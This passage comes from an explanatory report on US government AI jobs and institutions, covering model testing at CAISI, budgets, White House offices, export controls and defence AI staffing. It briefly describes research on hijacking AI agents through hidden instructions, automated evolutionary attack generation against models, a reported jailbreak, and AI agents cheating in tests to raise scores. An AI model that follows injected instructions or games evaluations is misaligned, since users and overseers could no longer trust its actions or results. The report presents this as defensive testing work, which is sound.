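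The cost would be small by federal standards. Twenty experts on $500,000 each would cost an agency $10 million a year, about $6 million more than paying them the current maximum. Even at that salary, an average Anthropic employee who took the job would be nearly $800,000 a year worse off. Higher pay would make much more difference to people who have no valuable shares, and the government should probably set its rates with them in mind.

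Fairness is a serious objection to paying AI specialists more. A biologist at CAISSI who designs tests for dangerous pathogens might reasonably resent earning $180,000 next to a machine learning engineer on $500,000, particularly in a year when everyone else's pay is frozen, and agencies could lose good staff as a result. But the government already accepts unequal pay where market salaries require it. Doctors in the veterans' health system and many staff at the financial regulators can earn far more than the GS maximum. The case for AI specialists is similar, and it is strongest where an agency can show that good candidates have turned down its offers because of pay.

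The risk of industry capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee, is much greater for some of these proposals than for others. Higher salaries might reduce it, since well-paid officials have less reason to please a future employer. The reserve would increase it, because its members would keep their company jobs and, presumably, their shares while working for the government. Recusal could keep them away from their own employers' models, but those are often the models they know best. If the government wants more people from AI companies, paying them more and requiring them to sell their shares seems safer than keeping salaries low and granting more waivers.

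## Testing and regulating AI in the US government

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's job is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. Compelling a company to act is a job for other offices, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

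In March 2026 the centre had agreements of this kind with three leading AI companies, according to NIST (2026). Under these agreements, its staff can test models before and after release and share the results with the company in confidence. The companies also waive their terms of service so staff can try to break a model's safeguards. Separate agreements with research groups such as METR and RAND give the centre access to private tests and data.

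All of this depends on companies' goodwill, and if one withdrew, CAISI would have to test the same public version of its models that customers use. Many Chinese models are easier to study because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

### What CAISSI's staff do

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Agent security | Attacking AI agents to find weaknesses, and writing guidance on building them securely |
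| Applied systems | Studying how people use AI in real work, including how much it raises productivity |
| Chemistry and biology | Testing what models can predict or design, and what that means for national security |
| Cyber | Testing how well models find software flaws and write code to exploit them |
| Frontier assessment | Comparing the most advanced American and foreign models, and briefing officials on them |
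| Partnerships | Managing agreements with companies and universities, and working on voluntary standards |

The work on agents is a good example of what a technical employee produces. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, such as sorting email, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in something it reads. To study these attacks, staff built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They described their first experiments in January 2025 and released their improved test code.

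The centre also built a system that invents attacks on AI models. Security tests often make a model look safer than it is because, unlike real attackers, they don't adapt when an attack fails. The system keeps the most successful attacks, varies them and tries again, a method called evolutionary search. Staff can then compare how much effort it takes to break into different models. NIST reports that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

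Other staff write guidelines, such as a draft on how to run reproducible automated tests. The frontier assessment team also writes memos for officials who don't read technical papers. CAISI set up and chaired a task force through which its staff worked with the NSA and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. Since June 2026, though, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA have been responsible for the classified tests of hacking ability.

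CAISI employs only US citizens, which excludes the many AI researchers in America who hold a green card or a visa. Staff work in person in Washington or downtown San Francisco, although NIST says some forms of engagement may allow other arrangements.

The February 2026 job notice for the frontier assessment team required at least a year of relevant technical experience. That experience could be unpaid, but a degree could not replace it. The notice also mentioned a possible one-year trial period. At the end of that period, the job ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest", so a good engineer could lose the job because a manager forgot the paperwork.

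The centre's best-known public results concern Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Senator Budd's office (2026) credits this work with exposing significant security flaws that businesses could then avoid. The centre has also published research on how AI agents cheat in tests to raise their scores. Results on American models are more likely to stay private because the agreements provide for confidential sharing.

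### Three names and a run of directors

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained at the time of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The technical work seems to have changed less than the name, since NIST was still presenting the institute's hijacking research as CAISI's own in March 2026. The centre was renamed a second time after Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on "Super Intelligence", and NIST had updated the centre's careers page by the next day.

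Leadership has been less stable than the research. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and then Anthropic researcher, as director. He started on a Monday and "was pushed out Thursday by the White House", according to a Washington Post report that cited anonymous sources and is quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were worried about his time at Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's reporting, the White House had only just realised that he had worked there, and he was asked to resign.

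The Commerce Department's account is milder. Sources told Mitchell that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Both accounts of the timing could be accurate, since most new employees are still completing paperwork in their first week. They differ over who made the decision and why. The Post's explanation seems more likely, because the administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the department gave no other reason for reversing the decision so quickly. Before giving up another job, anyone offered a prominent position would do well to ask whether the White House has approved the choice.

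Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's statement in April had simply called Fall the next director. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News.

### Publication and the White House

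In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI because of national security concerns. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let it publish as much as possible, arguing that open results help American researchers and companies.

The halt may not have been complete. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. Chinese models may have been exempt, or the halt may have begun later than the first reports suggested. By November, ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

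Some secrecy may be reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But this hardly justifies withholding everything, which hurts staff who want a public record of their work. It also conflicts with what NIST told Congress when it asked for money. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* sets a target of eight published reports on advanced models in 2027 with the extra funding, or four without it.

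The White House has also taken a larger part in running the centre. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

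In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. According to the centre's careers page, the centre still formally reported to NIST's director. Staff in this position may have one manager who appraises them and another who assigns their work.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. That hope is reasonable, because a test result is useless if nobody with power reads it. So far, though, the critics have somewhat better evidence. The centre has published less since the White House became more involved, and the extra money has not arrived. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result.

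### Money, staff and vacancies

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $100 million, largely because they measure different things. Federal Budget IQ reported that Congress allowed "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI in the 2026 budget year, within at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. NIST puts CAISI's existing budget slightly higher, at $11 million.

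NIST asked for $27 million for 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the request at $28 million, but the extra million appears to be an inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI programme. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He also wants to make the centre permanent by law, which would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to close it.

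Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The government is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap funding normally continues the previous year's spending, so CAISSI probably still has $10 million or $11 million a year.

The number of staff is harder to estimate. NIST's whole AI programme has 93 posts, only some of which are in CAISI. The requested increase of $16 million would pay for 34 more, so at the same ratio an $11 million budget would support about 23, though the real number could easily be ten higher or lower. Only about $5 million of the increase would go on salaries and benefits, with much of the rest going on research contracts, outside services and equipment.

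If it had the money, the centre would hire 34 people, including five AI research scientists, five scientists who design and run evaluations, and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Three of the proposed posts are for support staff, and the other 31 have a salary of $143,913 or $169,279.

None of the centre's six teams was hiring at the end of September, but the applied systems team was still taking part in a National Academies research associateship programme, which has application rounds in February and August. People who want to work at CAISI could apply to the programme while they wait to see whether Congress approves the new posts.

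### Posts that carry legal force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order AI companies to answer questions, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. Its staff enforce a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers AI products without mentioning them. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Its more recent inquiry into AI companies uses the same consumer protection powers.

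If Federal Trade Commission investigators find a violation, the commission can sue or negotiate a binding settlement. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

The FTC mainly hires lawyers, along with economists, investigators and some technologists. An AI specialist without a law degree would usually support a case by reading a company's technical documents, suggesting questions for its engineers and checking its public claims against its own tests. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also one of the four leaders of the president's Super Intelligence Force. But that body has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so FTC staff still get their legal powers from the commission.

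Export control staff can act faster and more drastically. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic shows how much force a licensing requirement can have, since it led the company to switch off two models for all its customers. The reasons for the letter remain disputed. Masnick (2026), in *dario amodei*, says the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, alerted the government. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* gives a different explanation. Staff handling such a case need to judge both a technical claim about a model and intelligence about who might be using it.

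The Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls. Its licensing officers, who often have engineering backgrounds, decide whether a company may ship a product to a particular buyer. Its policy analysts, some of whom are now in Schedule Policy/Career, draft the rules, and its special agents investigate smuggling and can make arrests.

The bureau is also much better funded than CAISI. It received $235 million for 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would raise this to $414.2 million, an increase of 76 per cent. If the final budget is close to that, export control could offer far more new jobs than model testing, though only some of them would involve AI.

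States also have enforcement jobs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and New York's attorney general can sue those that fail to report or that lie.

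Neither state makes developers get approval before releasing a model, so the work is mostly checking what companies disclose and acting when they break the rules. The attorneys general need lawyers to bring cases against violators. The offices that receive incident reports also need people who can tell a dangerous failure from an ordinary software bug. Former model testers would be well suited to that work. The teams will probably be small at first, since the laws apply to only a few companies. The states hire under their own civil service and ethics rules, so the federal rules on hiring, dismissal or shareholdings may not apply.

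## AI posts in the White House and the National Security Council

Most AI advisers in the White House hold coordinating posts. They have little money and few staff, but they help decide which options reach the president and who takes part when officials discuss them. This influence differs from statutory power, which comes from an act of Congress and lets the holder bind other people. For example, the head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse a company a licence to export AI chips. A White House adviser who disagrees can write a memo, call a meeting or get someone senior to telephone the department, but can't issue the licence.

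Dean Ball was a senior adviser on AI at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from mid-April to August 2025, according to MeriTalk. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he writes that most White House offices have "only shoulds", meaning they can recommend action but not require it. For influence, their staff rely on a mandate from the president or on being so useful that other officials want them in meetings.

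### The offices and their staff

The date after each name is that of the report or interview on which the entry rests.

| Office | Head | What its AI staff mainly do |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Michael Kratsios (October 2026) | Draft AI strategies and orders, and coordinate research policy |
| National Security Council staff | Marco Rubio, also secretary of state (2025) | Prepare decisions on chips, military AI and rival states |
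| Office of the National Cyber Director | Sean Cairncross (October 2026) | Coordinate the defence of computer networks, including against attackers who use AI |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Russell Vought (2025) | Review agencies' spending on AI and write rules on how they buy and use it |
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton, also director of national intelligence (October 2026) | Coordinate federal work on AI as a whole |

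OMB has the most direct power of these offices because agencies need its approval for their budget requests and must follow its instructions. The White House's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity gave OMB's director 30 days to find out whether any federal grant programme had money for people developing AI that detects software flaws. In working on that question, even an OMB official who never meets the president could affect which projects get funded.

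OSTP controls no budget, and in most administrations it has been the junior partner of the National Security Council (NSC). The NSC is formally a committee of the president and senior cabinet members, but people in Washington usually use the name for its larger staff, who prepare the committee's decisions. Rubio reorganised that staff in late May 2025. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball recalls that anything vaguely related to AI then passed to him by default. He thinks this strengthened OSTP inside the White House but slightly weakened it in its dealings with departments. A cabinet secretary can resist OSTP more easily when the NSC isn't also pushing for the same thing.

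The Super Intelligence Force could change the balance again. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By November, according to ABC News, the White House said Trump had formally established the Force.

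The Force has no statutory authority, so its power comes mostly from its members' other jobs. Ferguson's commission can sue AI companies, for example, and Kupor can change how agencies hire. People who want to work on the Force's issues would probably do best to look for jobs in its members' agencies. Fortune does not name Kratsios as a member, so OSTP may be losing the leading role it had in 2025.

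Being left out of a White House programme can matter a good deal to an agency. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The Commerce Department took part, but its model-testing centre, then called CAISI, was not among the bodies named, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026).

There seems to be no official count of White House staff who work on AI. Ballotpedia's *Trump White House has 411 employees, according to annual report* (2026) covers only the White House Office, which houses the president's closest aides, not OSTP, OMB or the NSC staff. Ball estimates that OSTP had 25 or 30 people when he left, compared with about 150 under President Biden. Only some of OSTP's staff worked on AI. The total number of people working on AI across all these offices is probably in the dozens.

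Ball argues that the smaller OSTP achieved considerably more than Biden's, partly because large teams fight over who controls an issue. He is not a neutral judge. He also says OSTP will need more staff to get its plans carried out.

### From first draft to signature

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is unusually well documented because Ball, its main drafter, has described the work at length. The plan began with an order Trump signed on 23 January 2025, which gave his science adviser, his AI and cryptocurrency adviser and his national security adviser 180 days to produce it with OMB and any agencies they thought relevant. Ball told Lawfare that when the White House approached him, it said leading the drafting would be a large part of the job.

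He wrote the first draft in roughly his first two weeks, relying mostly on research from before he joined. By late April, about three-quarters of the text matched the published version. Most of the next two and a half months went to clearance, which here means getting each agency to agree to the text, not security clearances. Officials call consultation with other agencies "the interagency process".

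The person who drafts a document, or "holds the pen," has the most influence when agencies disagree. If one agency wants a sentence made stronger and another wants it removed, the drafter has to choose. The agency that loses can appeal to someone more senior, but probably won't over every sentence.

Ball also decided what each agency could see. The plan has more than 90 recommendations, grouped under several dozen objectives. He sent each agency only the objectives that concerned it, which created roughly 20 to 40 separate consultations. Other White House offices received the whole text about a month before publication. The agencies received it just before publication, and even then he asked them to approve only their own parts.

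This reduced the risk of leaks and stopped officials from commenting on subjects outside their field, but it also made it harder for an agency to notice when a recommendation elsewhere in the plan conflicted with its own work. Ball tried to anticipate objections by having an AI model simulate the agencies' responses, but the model had no information about problems that an agency had never written down.

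Ball's discretion had limits. The plan calls for the government to enforce its controls on AI chips but doesn't specify what those controls should be, because the Bureau of Industry and Security writes its own rules. Ball also dropped a planned section on agriculture because he hadn't found enough proposals he was confident in.

A drafter has less freedom with an executive order, which tells agencies what they must do. Ball led the drafting of the orders Trump signed when he announced the plan, and these went through a fuller process with the agencies involved. Under a procedure dating from 1962, a draft order goes to OMB and then to the Justice Department, whose lawyers check that it is legal, before it reaches the president. An order can't override a statute or appropriate money, so the drafter needs to find an agency that already has the authority and funds to carry out each instruction.

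A national security memorandum also gives agencies instructions, but NSC staff normally manage it, and some or all of it may be classified. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI set specific tasks for many agencies and had a classified portion, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Ball says officials sometimes classify a discussion to keep people out, since everyone taking part then needs the right clearance and access to a secure room.

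### The campaign for chip export controls

Ben Buchanan held several White House posts under Biden, including special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he says that he and a few colleagues arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would determine who led in AI, so the United States should restrict China's access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, let them develop the idea while most of the White House was occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Export controls on the chips took effect in October 2022.

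The team had to persuade the rest of the government to adopt the controls, and the Commerce Department then had to write a rule under its export powers. Buchanan found the process slow but thinks some of it was justified, because the decision cut what was then the world's most populous country off from an important technology and affected an American company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He wanted tougher measures than Sullivan, who had to balance the controls against other interests.

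Buchanan advises students who want to influence policy to get closer to the technology, and his own regrets support this advice. He wishes he had used a different technical measure of chip performance from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, a couple of years earlier. Ball agrees that expertise gets people into meetings but found that it didn't help much with implementation. Knowing how a language model works did not help him get an intelligence agency to do something, which was one reason he left.

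### Ways in

The Presidential Personnel Office screens political appointees for loyalty to the president's agenda. Ball says every administration does this. His interviewers also tested whether candidates could work out the president's likely position on a question he had probably never considered, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI, and argue for their answer. A specialist who knows the subject but not the president's politics could easily fail that test.

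According to 80,000 Hours, most White House staff arrive after years in Congress, agencies or think tanks, and 41 per cent of mid-level and senior staff under Biden had Ivy League degrees. Strong contacts or proven expertise can sometimes make up for not having one.

Career officials can come to the White House on detail from their agencies. In July 2026, 46 of the White House Office's 411 staff were detailees. NOTUS's *Meet the Highest-Paid White House Staffers* (2026) explains that several of them earned the office's highest salary, $197,200, because their home agencies set their pay. The average for paid staff was $115,513. Axios' *Here are the highest paid White House staffers* (2025) put most special assistants to the president, a fairly senior political rank, at $121,500 to $150,000. A top-grade civil servant on detail can therefore earn more than a special assistant to the president.

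A special government employee is someone the government expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. This is about half the working days in a year, so the person can keep an outside job, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. David Sacks served on this basis as adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, without pay, until he left in March 2026. Part-time work is a handicap in a coordinating post, which requires being available at short notice. This was less of a problem for Sacks because the January 2025 order named his post as one of the three responsible for the Action Plan.

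Some people influence policy without taking a post. Barack Obama helped Biden's team with its 2023 AI order and met industry leaders and members of Congress about it, according to Good Morning America. Few outsiders have such access, but anyone can answer a public request for comments. The request for the Action Plan drew over 10,000 responses, and Ball found a few extremely useful, especially on power for data centres. He had little time to develop ideas in the job, so an outsider with a specific, finished proposal had a real chance of being heard.

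### Hours and tenure

On his first day, Ball had two hours to approve remarks that a State Department official would give in Indonesia. Another department asked how to spend $27 million before the money expired. At first he had 20 or 30 minutes to think about each such request, but by the end of the first month he had five at most. OSTP's emails are open to freedom of information requests, so staff have to write them with political opponents in mind.

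Few advisers last a whole presidency. Ball stayed about four months and Sacks about fourteen, though Buchanan worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, according to the Berkman Klein Center. The experience seems to help people find later work. Ball went to a think tank and then to OpenAI, where he leads a team on policy and internal governance, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported. Buchanan became a professor and advises companies including Anthropic.

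When the president changes, appointees leave and detailees return to their agencies, although OMB keeps most of its many career staff. As a result, everyone who understands a policy can be gone within weeks. Biden signed his national security memorandum on 24 October 2024, and Buchanan says the people who wrote it "were all out by January".

### Whether proximity is power

The usual argument for these jobs is that being close to the president gives an adviser power, and the experiences of Ball and Buchanan support it. Ball wrote most of a national strategy within weeks of arriving, and Buchanan's small group helped change how the United States trades with China. But both had strong support from senior officials, and people whose proposals got nowhere are less likely to give interviews about them.

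The influence of these posts may not last long, because a president can revoke an earlier executive order with a signature and without consulting Congress. Biden signed his main AI order in October 2023, and Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Revoking Biden's order did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it. Trump's order of 23 January, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, directed the same three advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that resulted from Biden's order. OMB replaced its rules on agencies' use of AI in April 2025 but kept the requirement that they appoint chief AI officers. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name and with different priorities.

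Biden's national security memorandum outlasted the order that had called for it. Trump did not replace it until June 2026, according to LeoDex's *Trump signs executive order to accelerate AI in military and intelligence*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the new memorandum as speeding up the use of AI in national security while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear.

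Policy ideas can also return after a president has rejected them. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called parts of Trump's June 2026 cybersecurity order "a rehash" of proposals in Biden's 2023 order and elsewhere, Eastern Mirror reported. Warner meant this as criticism, but it suggests that the earlier drafters' work was still of some use.

Agency rules tend to last longer than orders because changing them usually takes more work and companies and officials organise themselves around them. Buchanan points out that the chip controls survived both a change of president and heavy lobbying by Nvidia, the main company affected. But a new administration can still undo an agency rule. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a much broader rule that limited chip exports to most countries. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the new administration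 announced that it would rescind the rule.

Timing probably explains part of the difference, since the 2022 controls had more than two years to become established and the later rule had none. An adviser who wants a policy to last therefore has good reason to join early in a presidential term and get the policy into an agency's rules, budget or staffing while there is still time to defend it.

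## AI work in US defence and intelligence agencies

The defence department has the staff and money that White House advisers on AI lack. It had 695,248 civilian employees in January 2026, according to *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026). In its 2026 budget, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, more than a thousand times what Congress gave CAISI.

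Most AI staff in the armed forces and intelligence agencies build or buy AI for military use, write the rules for that use, study other countries' AI, or protect AI systems from theft and attack.

| Work | Main employers | What changed in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building and buying | Super Intelligence Office, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO); Defense Innovation Unit | Two reorganisations and a new name |
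| Setting rules | The defence secretary's policy staff | A new presidential memorandum on AI in national security |
| Analysing other countries | CIA and other intelligence agencies | Staff cuts |
| Protecting AI systems | AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA); Energy Department laboratories | A larger role for the NSA in testing companies' models |

### The employers after the reorganisations

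CDAO reported to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025, when he had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). MeriTalk reported that many of CDAO's leaders and technical staff had left by then. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganised the technology offices again and issued an AI strategy built around seven priority projects. Jack Shanahan, who once ran CDAO's predecessor, told Breaking Defense that he liked the rationale but expected friction, because the new structure blurred the lines between CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit and the department's chief technology officer.

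The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. It supports the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Palantir built Maven, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow and direct a battle.

Earlier in the year, CDAO publicly listed deputies for warfighting, intelligence and policy. By late November, its website named only the head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The Pentagon would not confirm who ran Maven, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty. Applicants may therefore have to ask who their manager would be and whether that person holds the post permanently.

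The Defense Innovation Unit, founded in 2015, buys technology that companies have already developed for the commercial market. Its staff find a military problem, invite companies to propose solutions and pay for prototypes. The work suits people who know the industry and can judge whether a product works. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has more jobs for people who want to build and run software themselves.

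The under secretary for policy leads the staff who write many of the rules on military AI. The best known is a directive on autonomous weapons, which the department reissued in January 2023. It required that these weapons be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many of them before development and again before use. It did not ban fully autonomous weapons.

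The CIA studies foreign AI partly through two centres it created in 2021, one for China and one for technology. The NSA's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, advises the military and its suppliers on how to defend AI systems. The Energy Department's Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories design or maintain nuclear weapons, so their scientists can judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build one. Contractors run all three laboratories, so most of the scientists are not civil servants and are not paid on the federal scale.

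### Three working days

The department's 2026 USAJOBS notice for "forward deployed engineers" gives a fair idea of an engineer's work, which includes finding out what users need, integrating software, automating tests and reviewing colleagues' code. An engineer attached to an army unit might spend the morning with supply officers whose forecasting tool keeps failing, and the afternoon tracing the fault to a database that another office controls. Getting permission to connect to the database could easily take longer than writing the code.

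The notice also mentions working groups with other agencies. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) quotes the promise that recruits will get access to "policymaking and national-scale impact". That probably means attending meetings and talks more than making decisions. CDAO's *Work with Us* described the more senior job of chief AI architect as "shipping capability", and contrasted this with writing policy.

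An intelligence analyst mainly reads and writes. The CIA advertises for science, technology and weapons analysts, who produce written assessments and brief policymakers. One of them might have to judge whether a Chinese laboratory trained its latest model on smuggled chips. The analyst leaves their phone outside the building, reads the overnight reports and drafts two pages. Colleagues who know the company or the chips then challenge the draft, and a reviewer asks how confident the analyst is and why. The analyst may describe the likely effects of tighter US export controls but, by convention, does not recommend them.

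A policy official makes recommendations but needs other people's agreement. The official might start the day with a question from Congress about drones, then revise a paragraph on human control that both the lawyers and the Air Force have objected to, and spend the afternoon preparing the under secretary for a meeting on whether to approve a new weapon. The work resembles the drafting that Dean Ball described at the White House, but the official has to consult a far larger bureaucracy. Policy work has lost some prestige in the department's technology offices. *Seizing the digital advantage at DOD* (Graham 2026) describes the chief information officer's plan to turn her office from a back-end policy shop into a more strategic unit.

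### Civilians, officers, reservists and contractors

Four people at neighbouring desks can do similar work on very different terms.

| Status | Authority | How long they stay | Freedom to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian official | Can supervise staff and, with the right appointment, sign contracts; cannot command troops | Indefinitely, or for a fixed term | Can resign at any time |
| Uniformed officer | Can command troops and supervise civilians | Two or three years in a post, often twenty in a career | Must complete any service owed and have a resignation accepted |
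| Reservist | An officer's authority while on duty | Often a weekend a month and two weeks a year | Similar to an officer, and the military can call them up |
| Contractor | None over officials; advises and builds | Until the contract or the company's need ends | Can resign at any time |

Officers bring recent experience of operations, but they often move on just as they come to understand a software project. Civilians and contractors tend to provide continuity, but only an official can accept a system on the government's behalf, even if a contractor is the only one who understands it.

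The Army's Detachment 201 fits none of these rows well. On 13 June 2025, the Army swore in four men recruited from technology companies as reserve lieutenant colonels in this new unit. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. Officers usually need about sixteen years to reach that rank. The four were to serve as advisers for roughly 120 hours a year, or three working weeks, and could keep their company jobs.

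These four lieutenant colonels command nobody, though officers of their rank often command a battalion of several hundred soldiers. They have less formal power than a mid-level civilian who can sign contracts, but generals will take their calls and they can speak as fellow officers.

The Army has long let doctors and lawyers skip the lower ranks through direct commissions, but army doctors rarely help to run its big suppliers. Palantir supplies one of the military's most important systems, and the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI three days after the ceremony. The timing is weak evidence of favouritism, because such contracts take months to prepare. The Army said it would keep the four away from projects that could benefit them or their companies.

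That safeguard covers a decision about a single Palantir contract. It does much less about general advice, such as a recommendation that the Army buy more commercial AI, which could enrich the whole industry even if no supplier is named. In practice, an engineer who gives up company shares to work at CAISI faces stricter limits than an executive who advises the Army for three weeks a year. That seems backwards, because the executive is likely to have much more influence.

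### War Force and the staff who left

On 30 June 2026, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched War Force, a military branch of the Tech Force. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours* describes an emphasis on AI talent. The official target in OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* is to attract hundreds of qualified applicants, which is vaguer and much easier than hiring hundreds of people.

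War Force recruits have to be US citizens who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and some will work inside individual military units. The posts are at GS-14, with pay starting at $125,776, depending on location. Appointments last two years, and agencies can extend them to four, but recruits have no right to a federal job afterwards. The application deadline moved from 10 to 17 July. There seems to be no separate public count of War Force recruits who have started work.

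Even several hundred recruits would replace only a small part of the staff the department has lost. Its civilian workforce fell by 82,940, or 10.7 per cent, between December 2024 and January 2026. Terrill cites a report that about 7,600 of those who left worked in IT, so 300 recruits would replace about 4 per cent of them. The recruits may well be better programmers than some of the people they replace, but they will leave within a few years, and somebody else will have to maintain what they built.

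The shortage is larger in cybersecurity. Mark Gorak, a senior official in the chief information officer's office, said in November that the department was 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). AI is becoming a compulsory part of cyber staff's training. Gorak also wants to hire people based on how well they do the job's actual tasks in a timed test on a simulated network, with AI to help, regardless of their education or experience. This could open some posts to self-taught security researchers whom a résumé review would reject.

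Intelligence agencies have been cutting staff too. In 2025 the CIA planned to cut about 1,200 posts over several years. The cuts at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, have been more abrupt. In June 2026 its acting director removed about 50 career and political staff in less than a week (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). Some people there on detail, a temporary assignment from another agency, apparently returned to their home agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*). A detail gives some protection because someone who loses the assignment still has a job at their home agency.

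### Who sets the limits on military AI

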